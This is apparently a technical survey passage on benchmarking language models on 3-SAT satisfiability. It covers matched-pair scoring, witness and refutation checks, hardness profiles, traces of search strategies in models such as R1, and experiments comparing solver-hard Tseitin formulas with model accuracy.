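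Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose a way to compare a pair score with chance. They calculate the probability that a model's correct answers, if placed at random, would produce no more complete pairs (pairs with both answers right) than the model has. For example, a model that gets 130 of 200 answers right on 100 pairs must have between 30 and 65 complete pairs, and random placement would give about 42 on average. If the model has 45, the probability is 93%. A model with 150 correct answers and 55 complete pairs has higher accuracy and more complete pairs, but its probability is only 37%, so it is less consistent than its accuracy would lead us to expect.

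Another correction comes from research on software vulnerabilities, where each pair consists of a flawed function and its repaired version. *AEGIS* (2026) subtracts the fraction of pairs with both verdicts wrong from the fraction with both right. Coin flips score 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and so does a model that always gives the same answer. However, the difference always equals s + u − 1, which is twice the accuracy minus one, so it discards the information about pairs. A tester could get the same number from ordinary accuracy on a balanced test.

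A high pair rate also does not show that a model can prove a formula unsatisfiable. On formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT correctly classified 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones, so its pair rate must have been between 69% and 73%. Selsam and colleagues found that the network starts with a low-confidence "unsatisfiable" and switches to a confident "satisfiable" when it finds a solution. They could extract a valid assignment from its internal state for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. Its "unsatisfiable" verdicts were its default answer, but they still counted toward its pair rate when it solved the satisfiable member of the pair.

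Matched pairs also differ from typical random formulas. If editing one clause makes an unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula satisfiable, the three variables in the original clause are frozen in the new formula, even at a density where a typical formula may have no frozen variables. A pair rate measures performance on these selected formulas, which may well be harder than others with the same density.

### Asking for a witness

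When a model must produce a witness, guessing the verdict correctly is not enough. The model could also guess a witness, but near the threshold such a guess is seldom correct except for very small formulas.

Scores fall considerably when models must also give a valid assignment. Wei and colleagues checked whether the reasoning behind each correct verdict in *SATBench* supported it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 83.0% of the satisfiable puzzles but a valid assignment on 46.1%. For o4-mini the figures were 95.0% and 73.2%, and for DeepSeek R1 they were 84.5% and 70.3%. Es-sebbani and colleagues found a wider gap for one model on structured 2-SAT.

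These figures probably understate the number of valid assignments. GPT-4o extracted each assignment from the model's working and treated any variable missing from the working as false, which can make a correct assignment invalid. When Wei and colleagues checked a sample by hand, GPT-4o's judgments were right 93% of the time, and most of its errors were incomplete extractions. A tester can avoid the problem by requiring the model to give every variable's value in a fixed format and checking the assignment with a program.

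Verdicts can also understate a model's ability. In *SATQuest*, with formulas in mathematical notation, o3-mini found a satisfying assignment for 86% of the satisfiable formulas. But when given pairs of one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula, it got both verdicts right in only 63% of them. It could have scored about 86% on the pairs by searching for an assignment and answering "unsatisfiable" whenever it found none. The prompts may explain the difference, since a model may be more likely to search for an assignment when asked for one than when asked a yes-or-no question.

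Requiring a witness prevents credit for guessing only on the satisfiable half of a balanced test. Sourav and Balwani, for example, require a valid assignment for satisfiable formulas but accept a verdict alone for unsatisfiable ones, so a model that always answers "unsatisfiable" scores 50%. Combining the requirement with matched pairs prevents this. The table shows expected scores, in percent, for five strategies on matched pairs, assuming that none of them produces a valid assignment by luck.

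| Strategy | Verdict accuracy | Accuracy with witness required | Pair rate | Pair rate with witness required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "unsatisfiable" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| "Satisfiable" at random 80% of the time | 50 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Finds 70% of witnesses, otherwise "unsatisfiable" | 85 | 85 | 70 | 70 |

Only the score in the last column is zero for every strategy that involves no search. Zhang and colleagues already asked for an assignment in their prompt, so a tester could compute this score from the same answers. They report that models with higher pair rates also gave more valid assignments, but their main results count only verdicts. The bottom row shows that a program that cannot refute a formula can still get full credit, even on the strictest score in the table.

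### Asking for a refutation

To find out whether a model has grounds for answering "unsatisfiable", a tester can ask for a refutation that a program can check. Solvers already produce these in standard formats. In the LRAT format, which *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains, a refutation is a list of new clauses, each with the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it. The last one is the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. The eight-clause formula of the first section has a refutation with four steps:

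- Clause 9 is "¬x or y", from clauses 1 and 2.
- Clause 10 is "¬x", from clauses 9, 3 and 4.
- Clause 11 is "x or y", from clauses 5 and 6.
- Clause 12 is empty, from clauses 10, 11, 7 and 8.

To check clause 9, a program assumes that it is false, so x is true and y is false. Clause 1 then forces z to be true, which makes clause 2 false. This contradiction proves clause 9. Clause 12 requires no assumption. Clause 10 makes x false, clause 11 makes y true, clause 7 makes z true, and clause 8 is then false. The program follows the listed clauses in order and never searches, so it can be short and reliable.

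The main obstacle to requiring a refutation is its length, which can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a checker to question several independent provers, so that the checker's work grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. This would not help a language model, because the provers still have to work through the whole refutation. A model that reasons correctly could also lose credit for a formatting error or for running out of tokens.

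Zhao and colleagues ask the model for something shorter, a minimal unsatisfiable subset. This is a set of clauses that has no solution but gains one if any one clause is removed. The model marks each clause as in or out, and a solver checks the answer. When the formulas were written in mathematical notation, o3-mini found a correct subset for 14% of them, DeepSeek R1 for 6% and GPT-4.1 for 2%.

These scores do not measure the ability to refute a formula, because a sound refutation may use unnecessary clauses. Without the minimality condition, though, the task would be trivial, since a model could mark every clause. The solver also does the refutation during the check, so a model that identifies the right clauses may not have derived a contradiction from them. Of the methods discussed here, only a step-by-step refutation tests that derivation, and it is practical mainly for small formulas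 whose proofs fit within the token budget.

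## What do hardness profiles reveal about how models search?

A hardness profile plots accuracy or effort against density, size or another measure of difficulty. Different search methods should produce different curves, so a tester can predict the curve for each method and compare it with a model's scores.

### Predicted curves

The simplest strategy is to return one random assignment. Its probability of success is the satisfiability ratio, which averages (7/8)^m for m clauses. With ten variables, that average is 26% at density 1, 7% at density 2, 0.5% at density 4 and 0.03% at density 6. The success rate falls steadily and does not recover at high density, because the strategy never reports that a formula has no solution.

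A greedy pass sets variables one at a time, follows forced values and never revises a choice. In *Approximate analysis of search algorithms with "physical" methods*, Cocco, Monasson and colleagues analyze this process in large formulas when each choice satisfies a random literal from one of the shortest remaining clauses. Below a density of about 3.003, a search that follows this rule hardly ever has to backtrack. Above it, the first pass almost always ends in a contradiction, although solutions exist up to about 4.267. As the pass sets values, it leaves some clauses with only two open literals, which are harder to satisfy. When the original density is 3.5, the remaining formula typically becomes unsatisfiable once about 22% of its clauses have two literals.

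The rest of the curve depends on what the program answers after a contradiction. If it answers "no solution", it classifies every unsatisfiable formula correctly. Its accuracy on large formulas is then fairly high below density 3, close to zero between 3 and 4.267, and close to 100% above 4.267. A program that never revises a choice can therefore produce an easy-hard-easy curve.

Local search can find a satisfying assignment but can't prove that none exists. *Solving satisfiability problems by fluctuations* reports that a plain version of WalkSAT, run without restarts, finds solutions in linear time up to a density of about 2.7 and needs exponential time above it. *Focused Local Search for Random 3-Satisfiability* reports that a well-chosen noise setting, which controls how often the program makes a random move, extends the roughly linear range to about 4.1. So where a local search with a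 step limit starts to fail depends on its tuning as well as on the formulas.

Complete backtracking with no limit always gives the right answer, so only the amount of search varies with density. If it has a token budget, accuracy falls at densities where the search tree is too large for it. The table assumes large formulas and counts runs that are cut off as wrong.

| Strategy | Satisfiable formulas | Unsatisfiable formulas | Effort |
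|---|---|---|---|
| One random guess | Accuracy falls steadily with density | Always wrong | Constant at a given size |
| Greedy pass, "no solution" after a contradiction | Fairly accurate up to density 3, then almost always wrong | Always right | At most one pass |
| Local search with a step limit, returns its last assignment | Accurate at low density, fails before or near the threshold | Always wrong | Rises to the limit |
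| Complete backtracking, no limit | Always right | Always right | Peaks near the threshold |
| Complete backtracking, token budget | Accuracy dips if the tree outgrows the budget | Dips near the threshold, recovers at higher density | Peaks, but cannot exceed the budget |

### A worked token budget

Suppose a model is solving formulas with 100 variables and uses 20 tokens for each step, where a step is choosing a value, recording a forced value or undoing a choice. A first pass through the variables takes up to 2,000 tokens. Suppose also that each branch of the search tree adds ten steps, or 200 tokens.

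The number of branches grows roughly as 2^(ωn), where n is the number of variables and ω depends on the density α and on the rule for choosing the next variable. *Analysis of the computational complexity of solving random satisfiability problems*, by Cocco and Monasson, cites values of ω between about 0.05 and 0.1 at the threshold. Cocco and colleagues measured ω at about 0.035 for density 3.5 and derived 0.292/α for very high densities.

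| Density | ω | Branches | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | about 0 | 1 | about 2,000 |
| 3.5 | 0.035 | 11 | 4,300 |
| 4.3, efficient branching rule | 0.05 | 32 | 8,400 |
| 4.3, inefficient branching rule | 0.1 | 1,024 | 207,000 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 3 | 2,600 |

With a budget of 32,000 tokens, a model that used the inefficient rule would solve most formulas far from the threshold but run out of tokens near it. With the efficient rule, it would finish at every density, so its accuracy would not dip near the threshold. Cutting the budget to 8,000 tokens would bring the dip back. These estimates are rough because they ignore constant factors and the wide variation between formulas of the same density.

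At ten variables, the largest size Hazra and colleagues used, the same exponents give at most 2^(0.1 × 10), or two branches. The exponential growth that makes problems near the threshold hard for solvers has barely started at this size, so a budget of several thousand tokens should be enough unless the model spends far more than 20 tokens per step.

### Comparing the curves with the scores

The standard models that Hazra and colleagues tested scored about 10% in the hard region on the menu puzzle. We can estimate the score for random guessing by averaging the satisfiability ratio across formula sizes, weighted by the number of formulas generated at each size. This gives about 4% near density 4 and 17% near density 2. In the hard region, then, the standard models did only a little better than picking dishes by coin flip. Random guessing is still a poor model of their behavior, because their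 accuracy was high at low density and recovered at high density.

The results better fit a greedy pass that returns its assignment even when some clauses are violated, combined with a tendency to answer "no solution" to long prompts. A greedy pass that answers "no solution" after a contradiction also does not fit, because it would have scored well above 10%.

R1 performs worse in the hard region, which rules out a complete and error-free search. Its performance stays flat as the satisfiability ratio changes. This rules out guessing and makes a single greedy pass unlikely, since both do better when solutions are plentiful. These results don't show whether R1 backtracks but makes mistakes, backtracks but stops early, or does something else.

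### What R1 and GPT-4o wrote

Hazra and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and matched passages to known search methods. One example is a satisfiable formula with ten variables that both R1 and GPT-4o called unsatisfiable.

GPT-4o went through the clauses in order and set a variable whenever a clause was not yet satisfied. When it reached clause 18, "¬x10 or x5 or x4", it had already set x10 to true and x5 and x4 to false, so the clause was false. Without going back to change any earlier value, it concluded that no solution existed.

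R1 first checked for clauses with a single literal and for variables that always appeared with the same sign. It then counted how often each variable appeared so that it could start with the frequent ones. It followed forced values until x1 had to be both true and false, traced the conflict to its choice for x6, and went back to change it. Hazra and colleagues found that R1 often returned to the choice behind a contradiction, skipping unrelated choices in between. Solvers also use this technique, called backjumping.

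The same run contained several errors. R1 used clause 18 to force x5 to be true, although x10 was false at that point and already satisfied the clause. It also relied on a value for x3 that it had undone when it backtracked. Finally, it reported that every path it had tried led to a contradiction and suggested that the formula was unsatisfiable, although it had not explored the whole tree. Elsewhere, R1 considered only 47 of 48 clauses.

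These annotated examples come without counts of how often each behavior occurred. The contrast between the two models is also less clear than the examples suggest, because Hazra and colleagues describe backtracking as the main approach that language models in general take on lists of clauses. In one of their examples, a model named the classic backtracking algorithm, set a single variable, declared the problem impractical to solve by hand and returned the answer for "no solution", so naming a method in the working does not show that the model carried it out.

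R1 also searched less systematically on the menu version of the puzzle, where it mixed backtracking with local search and had trouble translating the guests' preferences into clauses. In one case it proposed an order for a menu that had no solution. The other models mostly used trial and error on menus, which would explain why they returned so many invalid orders. A hardness profile measured on one format may therefore not reflect how a model searches on the other, even though the underlying formulas are the same.

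### Skipped branches

R1 tends to stop searching early, which can make it miss the solution to a satisfiable formula. But when a formula is unsatisfiable, "no solution" is the correct answer however little of the tree R1 has explored, so stopping early may even have helped its score on those formulas.

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, give a formula for a search that sometimes skips a branch. Let d be the number of choices on the way to a solution, s the number of solutions, and q the chance at each choice of not skipping a branch. The probability of finding at least one solution is

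1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^s.

If d = 11 and q = 0.95, the search succeeds 60% of the time when only one solution exists and 99% of the time when there are five. It therefore looks almost perfect when solutions are plentiful but often fails near the threshold, where they are scarce. If it reports "no solution" whenever it finds none, its accuracy recovers at high density, which gives another easy-hard-easy curve.

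The formula assumes that the search misses each solution independently. But solutions in the same cluster share many branches, so a search can miss them all at once, and having several solutions helps less than the formula predicts. R1's flat curve against the satisfiability ratio is some evidence that random skipping was not its main problem, since skipping should hurt most when there are few solutions.

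Other puzzles produce similar failures. Lu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, such as listing permutations and making 24 from four numbers, and made them write their steps in a fixed format that a program could check. They found models returning to the wrong choice point, using outdated values and repeating failed attempts. On one puzzle, the reasoning model QwQ-32B went back and forth between two failed attempts 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. *LongReasonArena* (2025) reports that a model tracing a word through a grid of letters found only 4.9 distinct paths on average and kept rechecking old ones.

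### Output length

Hazra and colleagues also measured the length of the models' output. R1's output grew roughly polynomially with prompt length, while the other models' output hardly changed. R1 wrote more in the hard region than at low density, just as a backtracking search does more work there. But its output stayed long well above the threshold, because R1 tried several approaches before concluding that a formula had no solution.

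A solver's effort would have fallen again, though not by much in formulas this small. The number of clauses to read and check also keeps rising with density. R1's output length is therefore consistent with a search that adapts to the formula's difficulty, but also with a model that writes more when the prompt is longer. The next section discusses formulas of equal length that differ in solver effort, which are needed to separate these two explanations.

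### A transformer built to backtrack

Some of R1's failures might come from the transformer design itself. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can decide every 3-SAT formula up to any chosen number of variables and clauses by writing out a backtracking search. The network in the proof has seven layers, and its width depends on the maximum number of variables.

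The network represents each clause as a list of zeros and ones, with one position for every possible literal, and represents the current assignment in the same way. It multiplies matching positions and adds the results to count how many literals in each clause the assignment has not made false. A count of zero means a contradiction, and a count of one means the remaining literal must be true. In the five-clause formula of the first section, once x and y are true, clause 3 has a count of one, so z must be true, which leaves clause 4 with a count of zero.

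A transformer's attention heads, the components that combine information from earlier tokens, can do this for all clauses at once. The network then follows a fixed list of priorities to decide what to write next. If every clause has a true literal, it reports "satisfiable". If there is a contradiction and a choice left to undo, it writes a backtrack marker. Otherwise, it records a forced value, makes a new choice or reports "unsatisfiable". It reads the current assignment only from the tokens after the latest backtrack marker, so, unlike R1, it cannot rely on a value it has undone.

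In the worst case, the search takes p × 2^(p+1) tokens for p variables, or 20,480 for ten variables. Pan and colleagues built the network and tested it on 51 sets of 2,000 formulas, with 4 to 20 variables and densities from 4.1 to 4.4. Some sets consisted of matched pairs of formulas that differed in one literal. The network got every verdict right and never wrote more than about 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, which is 139 for ten variables and 485 for twenty.

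A language model running the same search on ten variables, at 20 tokens per step, would need at most about 2,800 tokens, well within the smallest budget that Hazra and colleagues allowed. But the constructed network checks all the clauses without generating any tokens. A model that copied out 43 clauses at every step, at ten tokens per clause, would need about 60,000 tokens, which exceeds even R1's budget. A token limit can therefore cause a dip at ten variables only if the model uses a very wordy method.

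### What training produced

The construction shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training can find them. Pan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 formulas, each with a correct backtracking trace. One group of models was trained on formulas with 6 to 10 variables and the other on formulas with 11 to 15. There are more than 10^56 possible formulas with six variables alone, so memorizing formulas could not have helped much.

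At the sizes used in training, the models got more than 99% of verdicts right, even when the test formulas came from a different distribution, for example when a model trained on formulas that favored certain literals classified matched pairs. Pan and colleagues also checked whether every token in a trace was a legal step of the search. Between 86% and 99% of traces passed, depending on the combination of training and test formulas. In the worst case, 99.8% of the verdicts were right but only 86.1% of the traces were fully correct, so about one run in seven reached the right verdict after at least one illegal step.

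The models' accuracy dropped sharply on formulas with more variables than those seen in training, even at the same density. A model can therefore learn a search that works at some sizes without learning a procedure that works at every size. If a tester measured only the sizes seen in training, the model's density profile would be almost flat, like that of a complete solver, and only a profile over size would reveal the difference.

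### Does the written working show the search?

Everything learned from R1's traces depends on the assumption that its written steps are related to how it reached its answer. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Beyond Semantics*, using small transformers trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples included the steps of A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, so a program could check whether a model's own steps were valid.

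Models trained on correct traces solved 79.9% of new mazes of the type used in training, and 97.7% of those solutions followed a valid trace. On mazes that required longer searches than any in training, a model trained on a smaller set solved 16.2%, and about half of those solutions had a valid trace. The researchers also trained models on swapped traces, in which each maze came with the search steps for a different maze. These models never produced a valid trace, yet they solved 83.3% of the mazes, while models trained without traces solved 10.0%. On another type of maze, models trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for models trained on correct ones.

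Meaningless intermediate tokens can evidently help a model find correct answers, perhaps by giving it more room for computation or a consistent format to follow. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such tokens as reasoning, reports that accuracy dipped only when the training set mixed correct and swapped traces.

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained their models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. On one type of maze, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is relevant to R1 because it learned its long working through reinforcement learning. They also found that ranking mazes by trace length matched ranking them by difficulty almost perfectly on the familiar type of maze, but trace length was a poor guide to difficulty on unfamiliar types. Longer output in the hard region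 is therefore weak evidence that R1 searched more.

The maze results are limited evidence about R1. The researchers deliberately taught their models to write irrelevant steps, which nobody did with R1. Pathfinding also has fast algorithms, so a network may be able to do much of the computation internally. In contrast, there is no known practical method for solving large 3-SAT formulas near the threshold without a long search. But this second difference matters little at ten variables, where a large network might conceivably test many assignments without writing them down.

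Sourav and Balwani answer the objection by treating a model's written working as behavior, which can be informative even if it does not describe the internal computation. They labeled each sentence by its function, such as assigning a value or checking a clause, and compared wrong and correct traces for the same formula. When Llama3-8B failed on a satisfiable formula that Qwen3-14B solved, its working was about half as long as Qwen3-14B's and more repetitive, though it mentioned about as many of the clauses. Much of this may be a difference in style between the two models, since Llama3-8B's wrong traces were longer than correct traces from the larger Llama3-70B and almost equally repetitive.

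Their prompt for unsatisfiable formulas, described in the previous section, provides better evidence because it changed the procedure that the model wrote out. The share of sentences in which the model looked for contradictions rose from 6.6% to 11.0%, and accuracy also rose, as we would expect if the written procedure affected the answer. A bias toward answering "unsatisfiable" could still account for part of the gain.

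Looking inside a model avoids having to interpret its text. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of Sudoku solutions. They found individual neurons that detect when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell and then promote that digit. At least one step of constraint solving, filling in a forced value, therefore has an identifiable mechanism in this model. The finding covers a small network trained on one puzzle, and it does not show whether R1 has a similar mechanism or how a model might represent choices it needs to undo.

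### Which strategies a profile can tell apart

Some strategies are easy to exclude. A valid witness for a 25-variable formula near the threshold practically rules out a single random guess, because on average fewer than one in a million assignments satisfy such a formula. Correct "unsatisfiable" verdicts rule out a local search that always returns an assignment. A dip in accuracy rules out a complete search that makes no errors and has enough tokens to finish.

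Four other strategies can all produce an easy-hard-easy curve: a greedy pass that answers "no solution" after a contradiction, a search that skips branches, a complete search that runs out of tokens, and a complete search with occasional errors. A tester can separate some of them with further measurements:

- Score satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas separately. The greedy pass and the search that skips branches fail only on satisfiable formulas, while a search that runs out of tokens fails on both.
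- Raise the token budget. This should shrink the dip if the model was running out of tokens, but it does not help a greedy pass.
- Vary the number of solutions while keeping the numbers of variables and clauses fixed. Accuracy should rise with the number of solutions for a search that skips branches, and stay at 100% for a complete one.

It also helps to compare the model's mistakes with those of a known algorithm on the same problems. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes a model trained on the traces of a depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before trying the next. The model made more mistakes on the problems where the search made more. A second model, trained to give solutions directly, solved most of the same problems within ten attempts and explored different possibilities.

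Even these measurements cannot distinguish some strategies from each other. A local search that answers "no solution" after a fixed number of attempts and a backtracking search that skips branches both do better when a formula has many solutions, and both are right about every unsatisfiable formula. To tell them apart, a tester would have to examine the model's written reasoning or its internal computation.

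## Is a problem that is hard for a solver also hard for a language model?

Problems that are hard for a solver are not reliably hard for a language model. In the most direct test so far, two language models did worse on the formulas that took solvers more work, and a third did much better on them. In other experiments, models failed on formulas that backtracking can solve without reaching a contradiction.

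### Why random formulas cannot settle the question

Density and solver effort change together on random formulas, so a dip in a model's accuracy near the threshold can't show which of them affects the model. For example, raising the density of a 20-variable formula from 3 to 4.3 lengthens the search, but it also adds 26 clauses and lowers the average number of solutions by 97%.

Logic-grid puzzles have the same problem, with size in place of density. For *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 puzzles about a row of houses whose owners differ in attributes such as name, drink and hobby. They ran the solver Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the conflict counts. Most models struggled once the average passed 20 conflicts, but puzzle size could also explain this. The smallest puzzles have two houses and two attributes, with four possible arrangements, and the largest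 have six of each, with about 10^17. Larger puzzles tend to cause more conflicts, but they also have more clues to read and more cells to fill in, and every cell must be right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36.2% of all the puzzles but only 1.0% of those in the largest size group. The set has 40 puzzles of each size, so comparing puzzles of a single size would show whether conflicts matter independently of size, but the main curves combine the sizes.

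### Formulas with refutations of known length

A tester who wants to vary solver effort without changing density much needs formulas for which theorists know how long a refutation must be. Most of the known results concern resolution, a proof system whose only rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or ¬x", where A and B stand for the remaining literals of each clause.

The record of a failed search is a resolution refutation. Conversely, Chew, de Colnet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* that a clause-learning solver could follow any resolution refutation to its end if it made the right choices. If even the shortest refutation is exponentially long, such a solver will take exponential time whatever rule it uses to choose variables.

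Pigeonhole formulas are a famous example. They encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons each sit in one of n holes, with no two sharing a hole. They have one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, so four pigeons and three holes give 12 variables and 22 clauses. Simple counting shows that the claim is impossible, but Haken proved in 1985 that resolution refutations of these formulas grow exponentially with n. Other proof systems handle them easily, including one that *MaxSAT Resolution and Subcube Sums* (2020) describes.

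Tseitin formulas place parity conditions on a graph, a network of vertices joined by edges. Each edge is a true/false variable. Each vertex has a charge of 0 or 1, and the number of true edges at that vertex must be even if the charge is 0 and odd if it is 1.

The smallest interesting case is a triangle. Call its edges x, y and z, and give all three corners charge 1. Each corner touches two edges, so exactly one of the two must be true. The corner between x and z gives clauses 1 and 2 below, the corner between x and y gives clauses 3 and 4, and the corner between y and z gives the last two:

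1. x or z
2. ¬x or ¬z
3. x or y
4. ¬x or ¬y
5. y or z
6. ¬y or ¬z

Resolution refutes this formula in five steps:

- Clause 7 is "¬y or z", from clauses 1 and 4.
- Clause 8 is "¬y", from clauses 6 and 7.
- Clause 9 is "y or ¬z", from clauses 2 and 3.
- Clause 10 is "y", from clauses 5 and 9.
- Clause 11 is empty, from clauses 8 and 10.

A quicker argument is to count the true edges at each corner and add the three counts. Each true edge is counted twice, so the total must be even. But each count must be odd, and three odd numbers add up to an odd number, so no assignment works. The argument applies to any graph. In *Characterizing Tseitin-formulas with short regular resolution refutations*, de Colnet and Mengel (2021) state the general rule that a Tseitin formula is satisfiable exactly when the charges in each connected part of the graph have an even sum. Someone who recognizes the graph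 behind the clauses can therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable by adding up the charges. Resolution has no rule for adding parities and has to express every intermediate result in clauses.

### Why ladders are easy and expanders are hard

A ladder graph consists of two parallel rails joined by rungs. If we cut it between two rungs and add up the conditions of all the vertices to the left of the cut, edges wholly on the left count twice and cancel, so the sum involves only the two rail edges that cross the cut. It determines whether the number of true edges among these two is odd or even, and either condition takes just two clauses to express. Moving the cut one rung to the right adds two vertices and gives a similar condition on the next pair of rail edges. The work per rung stays the same, so the length of the refutation grows only in proportion to the length of the ladder.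 At the far end no edges cross the cut, and the condition becomes a contradiction.

In an expander graph, many edges leave every sizable group of vertices. If we add up the conditions one vertex at a time, in any order, then when half the vertices are in the sum, many edges connect them to the other half. A parity statement about k edges takes 2^(k−1) clauses, which is 512 for ten edges and more than half a million for 20. The number of crossing edges grows with the size of the graph, so this method takes exponentially many clauses.

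Theorists have proved that no cleverer use of resolution avoids the problem. Their results use treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1 and a ladder of any length has treewidth 2, while the treewidth of expanders grows in proportion to the number of vertices. Chew and colleagues show that when treewidth grows this fast and the number of edges per vertex is bounded, resolution refutations must be exponentially long. Their proof relies on earlier results that every refutation of such a formula must contain a clause with very many literals, and that a short refutation could be used to build one without such clauses. For regular resolution, a restricted version that corresponds to plain backtracking, de Colnet and Mengel show that refutations of polynomial length exist exactly when the treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of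 vertices.

Chew and colleagues also give an example in which the contradiction is obvious to a person. One half of the formula requires an even number of n variables to be true, and the other half requires an odd number. Each half uses helper variables to track the parity as it adds one variable at a time. The refutation is short if both halves add the variables in the same order, but almost always exponentially long if one half uses a random order. In earlier experiments, solvers ran out of time on the random-order version at about 50 variables.

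### Verma's comparison of expanders and ladders

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, by the independent researcher Lucky Verma (2026), used these two kinds of graph to separate solver effort from density. For the hard formulas, Verma drew random graphs with three edges at every vertex, which are very likely to be expanders. Each vertex gives four clauses of three literals, so the density is always 2.67. The ladder formulas are slightly less dense because the four corners of a ladder have only two edges each. With 12 vertices, an expander formula has 18 variables and 48 clauses, while a ladder formula has 16 variables and 40 clauses, a density of 2.5. All the formulas are unsatisfiable because the charges have an odd sum.

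At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose had on average 51 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders. Expanders were also harder for five other solvers, with ratios from 32 to 227 at this size.

The language models, however, received formulas of only 12 to 30 variables, because verdict accuracy is close to its floor on larger ones. Glucose's ratio was between 3.3 and 3.6 for expanders with 12 to 24 variables. In a graph that small, only a handful of edges cross any cut, so the exponential growth has barely begun. The difference in the formulas given to the models was therefore much smaller than the factor of 51 that the study cites.

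Each model received 243 formulas as lists of numbers and had to end each answer with a verdict; answers without one counted as wrong. The set contained 60 expander formulas, 60 ladder formulas, 60 unsatisfiable random formulas with a density of about 6, 60 satisfiable random formulas with a density of about 3, and three pigeonhole formulas. The table gives accuracy in percent. The conflict counts are Glucose's medians on formulas with about 24 variables, except for the pigeonhole count, which is for a single formula with 30 variables.

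| Formulas | Conflicts | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 2.5 | 92 | 100 | 38 |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 11 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Tseitin on ladders | 33 | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Tseitin on expanders | 113 | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Pigeonhole | 157 | 100 | 33 | 100 |

If formulas that are harder for a solver were also harder for language models, every model should have done better on ladders than on expanders. Llama 3.3 did better on ladders by 20 percentage points (p = 0.015, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two kinds were equally hard for it), and Mistral Large 3 by 17 points (p = 0.06). Llama 4 did worse on ladders by 32 points (p < 0.001). Pooling the three models gives a gap of only 1.7 points in favor of ladders (p = 0.74) because large gaps in opposite directions cancel. The disagreement between the models is more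 important than this average. The small mismatch between the formulas is unlikely to explain it, since the ladder formulas were shorter and included some two-literal clauses, both of which should have made them easier.

The other rows fit the solver's ranking even less well. Of the unsatisfiable formulas, the random ones were the easiest for Glucose, but all three models did badly on them. Two models got all three pigeonhole formulas right, though that is too few to support much. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the models were correct slightly more often on those that caused Glucose more conflicts (a correlation of +0.15).

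Every Tseitin formula in the experiment was unsatisfiable, which limits what we can infer about reasoning from the gaps. For the two Llama models, which almost always gave a verdict, accuracy is the share of formulas they called unsatisfiable. Llama 4 may have refuted more expander formulas than ladder formulas, or expander formulas may have made it more inclined to answer "unsatisfiable". Testing satisfiable twins of the formulas would help separate these explanations. Twins are easy to make by changing the charge of one vertex, which makes the sum of the charges even and leaves the graph, the number of clauses and their lengths unchanged.

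The results also call for caution because Verma, the sole author, recorded the criteria for success but cannot show that they predate the results. A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no verdict on 77.8% of the formulas, so Verma left it out. None of the three models in the main comparison is a reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't cover the strongest reasoning models of 2026. The results refute the general claim that whatever is hard for a solver is hard for any language model, but a model that actually backtracks might still follow the solver's ranking of difficulty.

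### The same formula under other names

Renaming a formula's variables or reordering its clauses and literals does not change whether it is satisfiable or the length of its shortest refutation, but it can greatly affect a language model's accuracy. Verma made 15 scrambled versions of each of five pigeonhole formulas, which had three to seven holes. Llama 3.3 classified all five formulas as unsatisfiable in their standard form, but only 6.7% of the scrambled versions. The drop ranged from 87 to 100 percentage points across the five formulas.

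Llama 4's accuracy hardly changed. It got none of the standard versions right and 6.7% of the scrambled ones, and the whole difference came from the smallest formula.

Llama 3.3 may have recognized the standard listing as a textbook example from its very regular pattern, which scrambling destroys. Verma tested this idea with satisfiable formulas made to look like pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly classified 19% of them as unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. This supports recognition as part of the explanation, but a model that relied on appearance alone should have made the mistake much more often. For Llama 4, the difference was only two percentage points. The experiment shows that a perfect score on a famous family of formulas can disappear when only the labels and the order change, but five underlying formulas and two models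 are too few to show how common such sensitivity is.

A solver's conflict count may also change after renaming or reordering, because solvers often break ties between variables by their position. A tester should therefore take the median count over several scrambled versions of each formula.

### Do models write more when a solver works harder?

A model could put more work into formulas that are hard for solvers even if its verdicts don't improve, so Verma compared how many tokens models used on expanders and ladders. The three models from the main comparison showed no sign of extra effort on expanders. Llama 3.3 used a median of 555 tokens on expanders and 557 on ladders, and Llama 4 used fewer on expanders.

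The more relevant test used a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with budgets of 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. The runs with the larger budget also used new, larger formulas. The medians leave out runs that were cut off or gave no verdict.

| Budget | Expanders | Ladders | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 tokens | 8,385 | 9,998 | 0.0115 |
| 32,768 tokens | 19,976 | 17,889 | 0.17 |

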